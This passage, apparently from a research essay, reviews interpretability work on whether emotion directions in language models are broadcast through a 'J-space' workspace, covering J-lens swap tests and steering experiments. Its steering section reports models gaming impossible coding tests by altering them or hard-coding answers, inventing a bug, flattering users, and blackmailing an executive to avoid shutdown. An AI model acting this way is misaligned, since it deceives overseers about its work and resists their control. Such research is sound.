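‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect on the final layer. The other two range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). A direction with an average effect of 4 and a value of 0.5 for both consistency factors scores 1, while one with an average effect of 2 and perfect consistency scores 2. In four open models, directions from the lens had higher values than random directions on all three factors. The researchers also trained small transformers on artificial sequences with several hidden variables, and the lens ranked longer-lasting variables higher, as their theory predicts.

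The J-lens favors consistent effects, so it could miss some of what broadcast theories describe. If each process uses the same content for its own purpose, the effects of that content might well vary with the task. Suppose "desperate" raises the score of "quick" by 1 when the model is fixing code and lowers it by 1 when the model is writing a letter of condolence. The average effect is zero, even though the model uses the direction in both cases. A direction could therefore be weak in the J-lens and still have a broad influence.

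The rotated vectors control for a different explanation, that a head might score well on any set of directions with the same uneven spread as the J-lens vectors. The rotated set has that spread but gets low scores, so the results must depend on where the vectors point relative to the weights. But the rotation also removes the overlap with the weights that the Jacobian creates, so this control can't separate the part of the result guaranteed by that overlap from the rest.

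SAE features are a better test, because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations without any information about their effect on the output. But Gurnee and colleagues sorted the features with the J-lens, and a feature with high kurtosis lies close to a few J-lens vectors, so it would overlap with the neurons as those vectors do. In the early part of the middle layers, however, the top features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Their gain should have been lower if it came only from resembling those vectors. The researchers infer that the J-lens captures only part of a model's true workspace, and that some SAE features come closer to it.

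Random directions are also a weak baseline. Ostrow and colleagues found that the main axes along which activations vary had surprisingly large average effects. In Qwen3-14B, these axes matched the J-lens directions after the first five. Adding them to the MLP gain experiment would show whether the J-lens vectors are unusual even among directions with large effects, or only compared with random ones.

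Two further experiments would settle much of the dispute. One is to recompute the lens while excluding the effect of the MLP block under test, so that its input weights can't enter the J-lens vectors. If the gain stays near 10, the guaranteed overlap isn't responsible for it. The other is to find the directions that the most neurons read and then check whether they lie in the J-space. This might also reveal widely read directions that have nothing to do with words.

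Outside experts differ on how much weight to give the measurements. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache describe the broad reading and writing of J-space content as "a signature of global broadcasting". Nanda replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and finds them convincing, but he is not persuaded of every detail about the J-space's structure, including these measures. He suspects that some of the evidence has other explanations or won't hold in other models. His caution seems right for the measures of reading, given the overlap built into the lens, but the results for writing are harder to explain in other ways.

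### Scoring an emotion direction

No published study appears to have scored an emotion direction on any of these measures. The appendices of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* report more measures of broadcast but no separate results for emotions. The vocabulary includes words like "panic", which appeared in the J-lens when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. But the vector for the word "panic" is not the same as a direction averaged from stories about panicking people.

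Later studies come close to combining the two methods but do not do so. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) derived eight emotion directions from 7,417 labelled texts and tested them with classifiers and interventions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) examined which words emotion directions promote, but used only the output matrix, not the J-lens. Directions derived from stories mostly promoted words for the emotion. Those derived from images were less clear, and one model's anger direction promoted words for a suit and for family roles.

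*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses directions for a model's persona to show how to read any direction with the J-lens. The researchers ranked tokens by the dot product of their J-lens vectors with the direction, and also approximated the direction as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. An experimenter could do the same with the "desperate" direction, then compare its kurtosis with that of SAE features. The directions from Sofroniew and colleagues come from about two-thirds of the way through Sonnet 4.5, well inside the range where J-lens vectors have high gain.

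An MLP block with four neurons can illustrate the gain. Each neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and blocks negative ones. Each writes along its own direction of length one, at right angles to the others. The median output for random input directions has a length of 0.5.

| Direction | Inputs to the four neurons | Output length | Gain | Effective number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 1.2, 0.9, −0.4, 0 | √(1.44 + 0.81) = 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 | 2.1² / 2.25 ≈ 2 |
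| "Hungry" | 1.5, −0.2, 0, −0.6 | √2.25 = 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 | 1.5² / 2.25 = 1 |

Both directions have a gain of 3, but the gain comes from two neurons for "desperate" and one for "hungry". Reporting the effective number of neurons alongside the gain would separate breadth from strength. The experimenter should also add each direction to real activations and measure how the block's output changes, since neurons that don't respond to a direction on its own may respond to it in context.

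A gain of 10 would be too much to expect. For ordinary concept directions, which Gurnee and colleagues also obtained by averaging activations, the J-space component held only about 6.5% of the variance. Its length is then √0.065, or about 0.25 times that of the whole direction. If the block amplified this component by 10 and the rest by 1, and the two outputs were at right angles, the gain of the whole direction would be

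√(0.065 × 10² + 0.935 × 1²) ≈ 2.7

An emotion direction's gain of 2.7 could therefore be typical of concepts in general, and only a comparison with other concepts would show whether it is. Measuring the gains of the direction's J-space component and the remainder separately would show which of them is responsible for the overall gain.

For tail energy, the experimenter would count how many neurons exceed the threshold for the "desperate" direction and compare that count with the counts for other concepts. If 60 of 10,000 neurons exceed it for "desperate", compared with 55 for "hungry" and 10 for a random direction, then "desperate" is widely read, but only slightly more widely than "hungry". For attention, the experimenter would count the heads that read the direction more strongly than they read nearly all random directions. Unlike the composition score, this count is not biased toward narrow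 reading.

Neuron matching and the search for broadcast heads need a whole set of directions. All 171 emotions could serve, but they overlap much more than most words do. A head that copied "desperate" almost perfectly might still produce something slightly closer to "afraid", and would then lose half its score for "desperate". Rotating the 171 directions together would give a control set with exactly the same overlaps. Comparing the broadcast heads found for emotions with those found for words would then show whether the same heads copy both between positions.

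Deleting the broadcast heads would test whether they matter, and the effect can be measured without the J-lens. The two prompts about a marriage share a sentence, and attention carries the difference in "happy" to that sentence. If broadcast heads carry it, deleting them should shrink the difference there more than deleting equally active heads from the same layers.

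## Whether many operations can use the same emotion content

If different parts of a model use an emotion direction as information, replacing that emotion with another should change what each part does in a way that fits its task. Researchers have tested this idea by swapping one country, animal or other everyday concept for another inside a model, but no published study appears to have done this with emotions.

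### The swap test

The test comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues swapped J-lens vectors, the directions that on average make a model more likely to say particular words. Let v_s be the vector for the concept the model is representing and v_t the vector for its replacement. The experimenter puts the two side by side in a matrix V and computes how much of each the residual stream h contains:

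c = V⁺ h

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the two amounts, c = (a, b), that come closest to reproducing h from the two vectors, allowing for any overlap between them. The experimenter then exchanges the amounts:

h′ = h + α V (σ(c) − c)

where σ turns (a, b) into (b, a) and α is the strength, normally 1. Everything in h at right angles to both vectors stays as it was. Multiplying this out gives

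h′ = h + α (a − b)(v_t − v_s)

A swap therefore steers the model away from one concept and toward another, by an amount that depends on how much of the original concept was there. If a is 3 and b is 0, a normal swap changes them to 0 and 3. A double-strength swap (α = 2) changes them to −3 and 6, so the new concept ends up twice as strong as the old one was.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 unfinished sentences such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". Each time, they swapped the model's representation of France for that of China in the same way, at every token position across a band of middle layers. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the model's answers for the capital, language, continent and currency became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic takes this as evidence of a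 single shared representation, because if each question had drawn on its own copy of the country, the swap should have changed at most one answer.

Typing "China" instead of "France" would also change all four answers. The swap is more informative because it changes the stream along a single line, after the early layers have processed the word "France". Anthropic's argument still has a gap because a J-lens vector is an average over many contexts. It could mix several separate copies of a concept, and an edit along it would then change each copy only partly. But that would make it hard to explain why the swap works so reliably for countries.

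The full experiment used four kinds of concept. Each kind had four concepts and four functions, such as a country's capital or language. Four concepts make 12 ordered pairs, so the 16 functions gave 192 trials. A trial succeeded only if the model's top choice became the correct answer for the new concept.

| Kind of concept | Trials | Successes at normal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 48 | 42 |
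| Months and animals | 96 | 34 |
| Number words | 48 | 0 |
| All | 192 | 76 |

At double strength, 101 of the 192 swaps succeeded. This overall success rate doesn't establish broadcast, which requires the same swap to work for every function. For countries, though, six swaps failed, affecting at most six of the 12 pairs, so at least half of the pairs changed all four answers.

Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present, as measured by the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector before any intervention. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The formula explains part of this pattern, because the swap hardly changes anything when a is close to b. Such a failure is not evidence against broadcast. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that differ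 from the J-lens vectors for "three" or "four".

Doubling the strength compensates for a weak swap, but Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that J-lens vectors are noisy estimates, so steering harder along one also adds more of its error.

All these prompts name the concept, but in a harder version the model has to infer it. Asked for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and after a swap from "spider" to "ant" it answers 6. On 50 such two-hop questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

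The vector for "ant" might work only because it already contains some of the answer, "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the inferred concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers computed the answer from the concept. Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B was less clear, because swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the inferred concept. He suspects that his questions were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris are so closely related in the model that it didn't need a second step. Emotions might have the same problem, since "afraid" and "hide" probably overlap too.

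### Tasks that do not follow the swap

Under workspace theory, well-practised processes can run without the workspace, so swapping one concept for another there should leave some uses of the original concept unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages that never name the language they are written in. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" and gave the model four kinds of task.

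| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task changed to match the swap almost every time, while the answers to the other two hardly changed. The word for the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four, so its presence there doesn't show that a task depends on it.

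The researchers made this swap only at the tokens of the question. When the model continued the passage, it could still attend to the passage's unaltered activations. The result would be stronger if they had swapped the language at the passage's tokens too.

In a second experiment, on line length, the researchers did swap at every position. A model that continues text with fixed-width lines has to track how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and a swap from the forties to the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S, although the model never wrote a number. The same information can therefore guide one process outside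 the J-space and enter the J-space when another task requires it.

Gurnee and colleagues studied tone, which is close to emotion. They showed the model the same passage after two different questions. When asked what word comes next, the model made a prediction that suited the tone, but the tone's name appeared in the J-lens at few or no positions. When the model was asked what the tone was, the name appeared at several. A model might likewise continue a frightened character's speech convincingly without "afraid" entering the J-space, and there would then be nothing there to swap.

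### Removing the J-space content

A swap changes one concept at a time, so to find out which tasks need any J-space content at all, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks.

Even the heaviest version, which covered the most layers, barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements and finding answers in a text. But accuracy on two-hop questions fell nearly to zero, and summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, with its J-space intact. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then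 held the intermediate results.

Gurnee and colleagues see this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the format of the tasks may also matter. In most of the spared tasks, the model chooses among given options or copies from a text, while in most of the impaired ones it has to produce something new. For example, the researchers count recalling a single fact as automatic, yet performance fell on TriviaQA, which has open-ended factual questions. Giving the model the same questions in both formats would help separate the two explanations.

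If the model can tell positive text from negative text without its strongest J-space content, a classification task is a poor test of whether emotion content is broadcast.

Descriptions of feelings, however, did depend on the J-space. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to describe the experience of somebody waiting by the phone for news they dread. When they removed the top J-space content from the first third of the layers where the J-space is active, the descriptions stayed detailed and coherent but read more like a log of events. Disturbances of the same size along other directions had much less effect. Experiential language also became rarer in stories, while their quality fell only slightly. This experiment removed whatever was most active, so it doesn't show that emotion concepts in particular were responsible.

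### The J-space part of a concept and the remainder

J-lens vectors stand for words, while emotion directions are averages of activations. Gurnee and colleagues connected the two kinds of direction by splitting averaged concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a remainder:

v = v_J + v_R

Here v_J is the vector's J-space component, and the remainder, v_R, is everything else.

For the two-hop questions, the researchers computed a vector for each inferred concept, such as China, without using the J-lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues made their emotion directions in much the same way. The J-space part of these vectors explained only about 10–15% of their variance. The researchers then swapped the J-space part and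 the remainder separately on 90 questions.

| What they swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space parts of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| Remainders | 28% |
| Remainders, with the concept's J-space content held at its original value | 6% |

When the researchers changed only the remainder (third row), later layers could compute the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space. Blocking this route removed most of the effect (last row), so an intervention made outside the J-space can still act mainly through the J-space.

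The contrast was sharper when the model only had to name something it had thought of, such as a sport. All the changes in this test were the same size. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for the J-lens vectors themselves. Swapping the remainders had no effect when the J-space content was held fixed.

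These experiments measured only whether the model gave a particular answer, so they don't show that the remainder has no effect. The remainder holds most of the vector's variance and could affect tone, fluency or how cautiously the model acts without changing a one-word answer. These are the effects we would expect if an emotion modulated the model's behavior.

### The choice task with a happy or sad outcome

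The published experiment closest to an emotion swap is a choice task. The prompt gives the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and states that the latest outcome made it either happy or sad. The model then decides whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and replies with a single letter. Sonnet 4.5 chose A after the happy outcome and B after the sad one.

At the full stop that ends the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy case and "switch" and "change" in the sad case. The prompt mentions both strategies, so these words were not just repeated from it. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced each prompt's strategy directions with those from the other prompt. This reversed the choices, so the happy prompt produced B and the sad one produced A.

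Nanda finds this example particularly convincing because representing "repeat" or "switch" at the full stop has no obvious use in predicting the next token. He describes a chain in which the model first computes whether it is happy or sad, then which strategy to follow, and then which letter to give.

The swap acted on the second link of that chain. It shows that the choice depends on the strategy, but not how the model got from "happy" to "repeat". The model may have used an emotion concept, or it may have treated "happy" and "sad" as labels for winning and losing. Even if it did use an emotion concept, the result shows only one use of it, in a single decision.

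A fuller experiment would swap "happy" for "sad" in earlier layers and check whether the strategy changes as well as the choice. Holding the strategy at its original value during this swap would show whether the emotion affects the choice other than through the strategy. Repeating both steps with "won" and "lost" in the prompt would show whether the emotion words matter.

### A swap test for emotions

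The missing test would be an emotion version of the France-to-China swap. It could start from a scene that implies fear without naming it, such as a woman alone in a house who hears the floorboards creak upstairs and holds her breath to listen. The experimenter would replace "afraid" with "proud" in the middle layers at every position, using the same swap for different questions.

| Question | Answer that fits "afraid" | Answer that fits "proud" |
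|---|---|---|
| What sort of event usually causes this feeling? | A threat | An achievement |
| What does someone who feels like this tend to do? | Hide | Show off |
| What is the opposite feeling? | Calm | Ashamed |
| How does their face look? | Wide-eyed | Smiling |
| What is the first letter of the feeling's name? | A | P |

The last question follows the line-length experiment, and no fixed set of responses to fear would include the letter A.

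"Afraid" and "proud" also differ in pleasantness, so a process that uses only pleasantness could change the face from wide-eyed to smiling without using pride itself. Swapping "afraid" for "angry" would keep the emotion unpleasant. If the likely action then changes from hiding to confronting somebody, and the face from wide-eyed to frowning, the processes behind those answers are using the particular emotion.

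Several controls carry over from the earlier experiments. The experimenter should:

- Measure how strongly "afraid" is present before the swap, and analyse the weak cases separately.
- Make changes of the same size along matched random directions, and swap pairs of concepts that aren't emotions.
- Swap the answers directly, for instance "hide" for "show off". If the model derives the action from the emotion, the emotion swap should work in earlier layers than the answer swap does.

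The choice of layers also matters because different operations can depend on a concept at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. When they removed "France" from the early layers of the J-space's range, the model could still name the country almost as well, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Removing "France" from the late layers made the model less likely to say it in both tasks. An emotion swap in too narrow a band of layers could therefore miss some of the operations that use the emotion.

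An emotion may also lack a suitable J-lens vector. The standard lens covers only single-token words, and its swaps work much less well for words of several tokens. For those, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens, which averages activations from passages that stop just before the word would appear. One word can also cover several representations. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, suggest that a model's true workspace might distinguish a dog that does something from a dog that something happens to, although both would be "dog" in the J-lens. Similarly, Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, so a swap of "afraid" might need to change both.

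Many of the tools for the test already exist. *jspace lenses* provides J-lenses for five open models, including a version of Gemma-4-E4B, whose emotion directions researchers have studied. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers eight models and includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B.

The experimenter can look for modulation at the same time by recording features that the questions don't ask about, such as the tone of the reply and how much risk the model accepts in an unrelated decision.

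| Result of the swap | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| All the answers follow, including the first letter | Several operations use the same emotion content, as broadcast requires |
| Only the name of the emotion or its first letter changes | The content supports report, and the other answers rely on something else |
| The answers stay the same, but tone or caution shifts in the same way whatever the question | Modulation without broadcast |
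| The answers follow, and tone or caution shifts too | Both broadcast and modulation |
| Nothing changes, and "afraid" was barely present beforehand | No conclusion |

A single success rate would hide the difference between some of these results. Suppose the experimenter uses four emotions, which make 12 ordered pairs, and asks five questions for each pair. If 30 of the 60 swaps succeed, the swaps may have changed all five answers for six pairs, or only two or three answers for every pair. The first result would support broadcast for some emotions, while the second might mean that only a few operations use the content.

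Varying an emotion's strength separately from its identity would also help. A normal swap replaces some amount of "afraid" with the same amount of "proud", so it changes which emotion is present but not how much. The experimenter could instead double the amount of "afraid". An operation that uses the emotion's identity should still give "hide" as the likely action, perhaps with more confidence. Under modulation, caution should increase with the amount. This comparison isn't decisive on its own, because an operation can use both identity and strength, as when a frightened person hides or runs depending on how afraid they are.

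The experimenter could then split the averaged "afraid" and "proud" directions into their J-space parts and remainders, and swap the J-space parts and the remainders separately, at equal size. If emotions behave like the concepts in the two-hop questions, swapping the J-space parts should change most of the answers. Swapping the remainders should change fewer, and almost none when the emotion's J-space content is held fixed.

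Tone and caution might behave differently. If swapping the remainders shifts them while the J-space content is held fixed, the emotion influences them without going through the J-space, and modulation is the more likely explanation. If the shift disappears, the model's caution also depends on the J-space content, and the emotion would affect caution through the same representation that the model uses to answer questions about the emotion.

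## Effects of emotion steering on tasks unrelated to emotion

Researchers can also use a model's behavior to measure how broadly an emotion direction influences it. They steer the model along the direction, give it a variety of tasks and count how many of its scores change. This method doesn't show which components carried the effect, but it can detect changes in caution, tone or accuracy that swapping one concept for another might miss.

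### Preferences, cheating and flattery in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues ran several such experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To measure the model's preferences, they wrote 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful to unsafe, and asked it to choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They compared the model's scores for the answers "A" and "B" and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The ratings included 2,465 for being trusted with something important to someone, 1,374 for formatting data into tables, and 583 for helping to defraud elderly people.

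The researchers then measured the model's activation along each emotion direction while it read about each activity on its own. Activation along "blissful" was higher for activities with higher ratings (r = 0.71), and activation along "hostile" was lower (r = −0.74). To test whether the directions influence preferences, they steered at the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. At a strength of 0.5, "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that wins half of its comparisons with an equally rated one would win about 77% after gaining 212 points and about 15% after losing 303. Across 35 emotions, the more positively an emotion's activation had correlated with the ratings, the more steering with it raised them (r = 0.85).

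To measure cheating, they used seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass, including the list-adding task. The model could report the tests as impossible or cheat, for example by altering the tests or writing the expected answers into the code. As the steering strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. Over the same range for "calm", it fell from about 65% to about 10%. On the list-adding task, the model cheated 30% of the time without steering, every time at +0.05 "desperate", and never at −0.05.

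The model sometimes cheated without visible emotion. In one transcript steered toward "desperate", it took the shortcut for evenly spaced lists with no sign of distress. Steering away from "calm" led to the same shortcut, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." A study that measured only the text's emotional tone would have missed the effect in the first transcript.

Sofroniew and colleagues also scored sycophancy (inappropriate agreement with the user) and harshness. Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering toward "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy. For example, when a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed. The model suggested that the user might have extraordinary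 intuition when it was steered toward "loving", and it swore and told the user to see a psychiatrist at once when it was steered away from "calm".

In one scenario, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports a blackmail rate of 22% without steering. Steering toward "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and steering toward "calm" reduced it to zero.

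These effects are large, but we can't infer from them how many of 100 arbitrary tasks would change, because the researchers chose situations in which emotion might matter. Cheating under pressure, for example, is one of the first places to look for an effect of desperation. All of these experiments also depend on one model's decisions about which activity to prefer, whether to admit failure, whether to contradict a user and whether to threaten somebody. If the emotion directions act on a small group of components that weigh up options, that group alone could produce all the results.

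### Reasoning, coding and recall

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested steering on logic questions, programming and mathematics, which have less obvious links to emotion. They steered Qwen3-8B along three general dimensions instead of individual emotions: valence (how pleasant an emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). They found SAE features for each dimension by giving the model the same task with different emotional labels.

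Accuracy usually peaked at a moderate setting and fell at the extremes. In relative terms, the best valence setting improved on the neutral one by an average of 3.4%, the best arousal setting by 4.7%, and the best dominance setting by up to 14.5%. In a second run on the logic questions, for example, positive valence raised accuracy from 57.5% to 60.7%, a relative gain of 5.6%. Picking the best of several settings exaggerates the gain, because chance alone will make one look better than neutral.

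The comparison with random features is more convincing. On the logic questions, the gap between the best and worst settings was 34.1% of average accuracy with the chosen valence features and 3.4% with random ones. In this model, valence therefore affects reasoning far more than an arbitrary disturbance does.

Part of the effect may come from the length of the replies. The model was 33.1% more likely to give a readable answer before reaching the length limit with positive valence than with negative valence. If missing answers count as wrong, a change in when the model stops would alter its accuracy on logic, code and mathematics even if its reasoning stayed the same.

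The researchers also built an agent in which Qwen3-8B planned a task, decided whether to revise the plan and carried it out. Emotion steering changed the planning and the decisions much more than the execution, which mostly involved using tools. Tasks that involve carrying out a plan could therefore be more sensitive to emotion steering when they leave more of the planning to the model.

Models seem to stay accurate on factual questions when steered toward an emotion. In *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), a model steered toward various emotions answered 89.6% of factual questions correctly, compared with 90.1% when prompted to express them. The steered text also conveyed the intended emotion more often (69.8% against 53.1%). But this compares two ways of producing emotion, and both could have affected accuracy. Results also varied by emotion.

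Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured recall and choice in the same setting. They built a direction from unpleasant to pleasant states using short passages about four positive states, such as relief, and four negative ones, such as dread. A model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. They then had the model process the finished text again and steered it only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking which zone the model wanted to continue in.

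In five of seven open models, more pleasant steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. The text was identical in every condition, so only the model's stored attention keys and values could carry this effect. When the researchers instead asked for a word-for-word copy of the first passage about a zone, most models remained about as accurate as before.

### Replications on open models

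The arrangement of emotion directions has replicated well. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that the similarities among 21 emotions were nearly the same in five small models. van der Ben and colleagues recovered an axis that matched human ratings of pleasantness about as well as Claude's did (r = 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 0.81 in Claude). Arousal replicated less well, with correlations of 0.21 or less using stories written by Apertus and up to 0.45 using stories written by Gemma.

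However, a shared arrangement is weak evidence of shared effects on behaviour, because it may just reflect how people write about emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues expected even a simple numerical representation of their stories to show similar structure.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with the same number of emotions and stories. Activity along the emotion directions correlated with the model's preferences much as it had in Claude, but steering had the opposite effect. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between each emotion's association with preference and its steering effect was −0.962, and steering moved the ratings in the expected direction for only three emotions. Hong counts nine of 11 criteria as passed, and this correlation is among them because its criterion considered its size, not its sign.

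The effects were also tiny. "Content" lowered the ratings by 4.6 points and "hostile" raised them by 0.7. The range of Llama's ratings was narrower than Claude's, but by less than a factor of four, so it can't explain an effect about 50 times smaller. Hong thinks positive steering made Llama rate unsafe and unpleasant activities so much lower that the average fell. Another possible reason is that Hong steered at a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model, while steering Claude strongly affected its preferences only in the middle layers.

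An earlier run by Hong used only four categories of activity, and all ten emotions moved the ratings in the expected direction. The sign of the average effect may therefore depend on which activities are on the list.

*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, recovered the pleasantness axis at every layer tested, but the second axis separated hostile from tranquil states and did not clearly correspond to arousal. Its only behavioural experiment was the blackmail scenario, with 100 trials per condition. The model blackmailed in 86% of trials without steering, 89% when steered toward "desperate", 91% when steered away from "calm" and 82% when steered toward "calm". The rates fall in the expected order, but the nine-point gap between the highest and lowest is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 86% baseline also left little room for an increase.

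Berg and Kaiser's results were weakest in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-3-27B became less likely to choose a zone the more they steered it in either direction, and its recall became much worse at high steering strengths. General disruption may therefore have hidden an effect of pleasantness.

Comparing models is harder because the same nominal steering strength can have very different effects. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models at similar strengths, and activity along the target emotion rose in all of them. The increase ranged from 16 units in a Llama model to 7,591 in a Gemma model, mostly because activations are much more unevenly spread in some models than in others. A fair comparison of breadth would match the models on an observed effect, such as how emotional their text sounds, instead of on steering strength.

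### A battery of tasks

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best template for a broader test. The researchers chose 67 behaviours in advance, such as asking for clarification or refusing a request, and measured how steering toward each one affected all the others. They used 96 prompts on varied subjects, five steering strengths and four replies at each strength. Another language model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours, and the researchers fitted a line to each score against steering strength. They also corrected for the thousands of comparisons, since many would otherwise look significant by chance.

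In three open models, steering one behaviour affected another in 33% to 50% of pairs, or 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. A typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. The number of behaviours changed varied greatly between directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward taking initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed nine. An emotion direction that changed 25 behaviours would therefore have broad effects, but so do most directions that represent something meaningful.

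A study of emotion directions could follow the same plan with a few changes:

- The experimenter should choose the tasks, the scores and the threshold for a change before steering. The list should include tasks that emotion might plausibly affect, such as negotiating, and ones it shouldn't, such as sorting a list or converting units.
- Each task needs several strengths in both directions, with the highest still low enough for the model to write coherently.
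- The controls should include matched random directions and directions for other concepts, such as hunger.
- The analysis should report general damage to the model separately from consistent shifts in its behaviour.

Each control rules out a different explanation. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made their controls by randomly dividing the training examples into two groups and subtracting one group's average from the other's, which keeps the method but removes the concept. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* also used directions at right angles to the emotion directions. It tested whether the emotion directions had a more selective effect than the controls, and did not assume the controls would have no effect. Berg and Kaiser built control directions for indoor versus outdoor, large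 versus small, and fast versus slow. These had smaller effects than the pleasantness direction in the five models where pleasantness clearly affected choice.

Damage to performance should be scored separately because it can dominate a total that counts improvements and losses alike. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured side effects by squaring each change in a score, so improvements and losses both added to the total. Of 990 changes outside the targeted behaviour, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total. An emotion direction could therefore get a high breadth score by making a model worse at everything.

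Stronger steering also tends to do more damage. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which moderate steering lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points, while strong steering made the writing noticeably worse. Yang and colleagues scored fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding and instruction following separately, using 500 concepts for tests that took less compute, such as MMLU, and 50 for those that took more, such as mathematics. They found that methods generally produced more side effects as they expressed the target concept more strongly.

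Steering in both directions gives a simple way to separate the two kinds of change. Let y(s) be the score on a task at strength s. Then

shift = [y(s) − y(−s)] / 2

symmetric loss = y(0) − [y(s) + y(−s)] / 2

Suppose a model solves 80% of arithmetic problems without steering, 70% when steered toward "desperate" and 74% when steered away from it. The shift, which is half the difference between the two steered scores, is −2 points. The symmetric loss, which is their average drop from the unsteered score, is 8 points. Most of the decline therefore occurs whether the model is steered toward "desperate" or away from it. Some of Berg and Kaiser's control directions had this pattern, making the model avoid the steered zone whichever way they steered.

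The symmetric part can arise without damage. In the list-adding task, cheating rates of 0%, 30% and 100% give a shift of 50 points and a symmetric loss of −20, because the unsteered rate of 30% had more room to rise than to fall. Separate tests of fluency and general ability are therefore still necessary.

Suppose that "desperate" changes 12 of 20 tasks and that random directions typically change nine. The emotion then accounts for at most three extra tasks, and possibly none. If a random direction had a 45% chance of changing each task independently, it would change 12 or more about 13% of the time. The true probability could be higher because tasks aren't independent. For example, a direction that shortens replies may affect many of them together. The experimenter should therefore measure how much the number of changed tasks varies across random directions. If 12 of 99 random directions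 change at least 12 tasks, the result for "desperate" is unremarkable. If none changes more than ten, the result is good evidence that "desperate" has a broader effect than random directions do.

Separating damage from shifts might make the result clearer:

| Direction | Tasks changed | Symmetric loss only | Shift, with or without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
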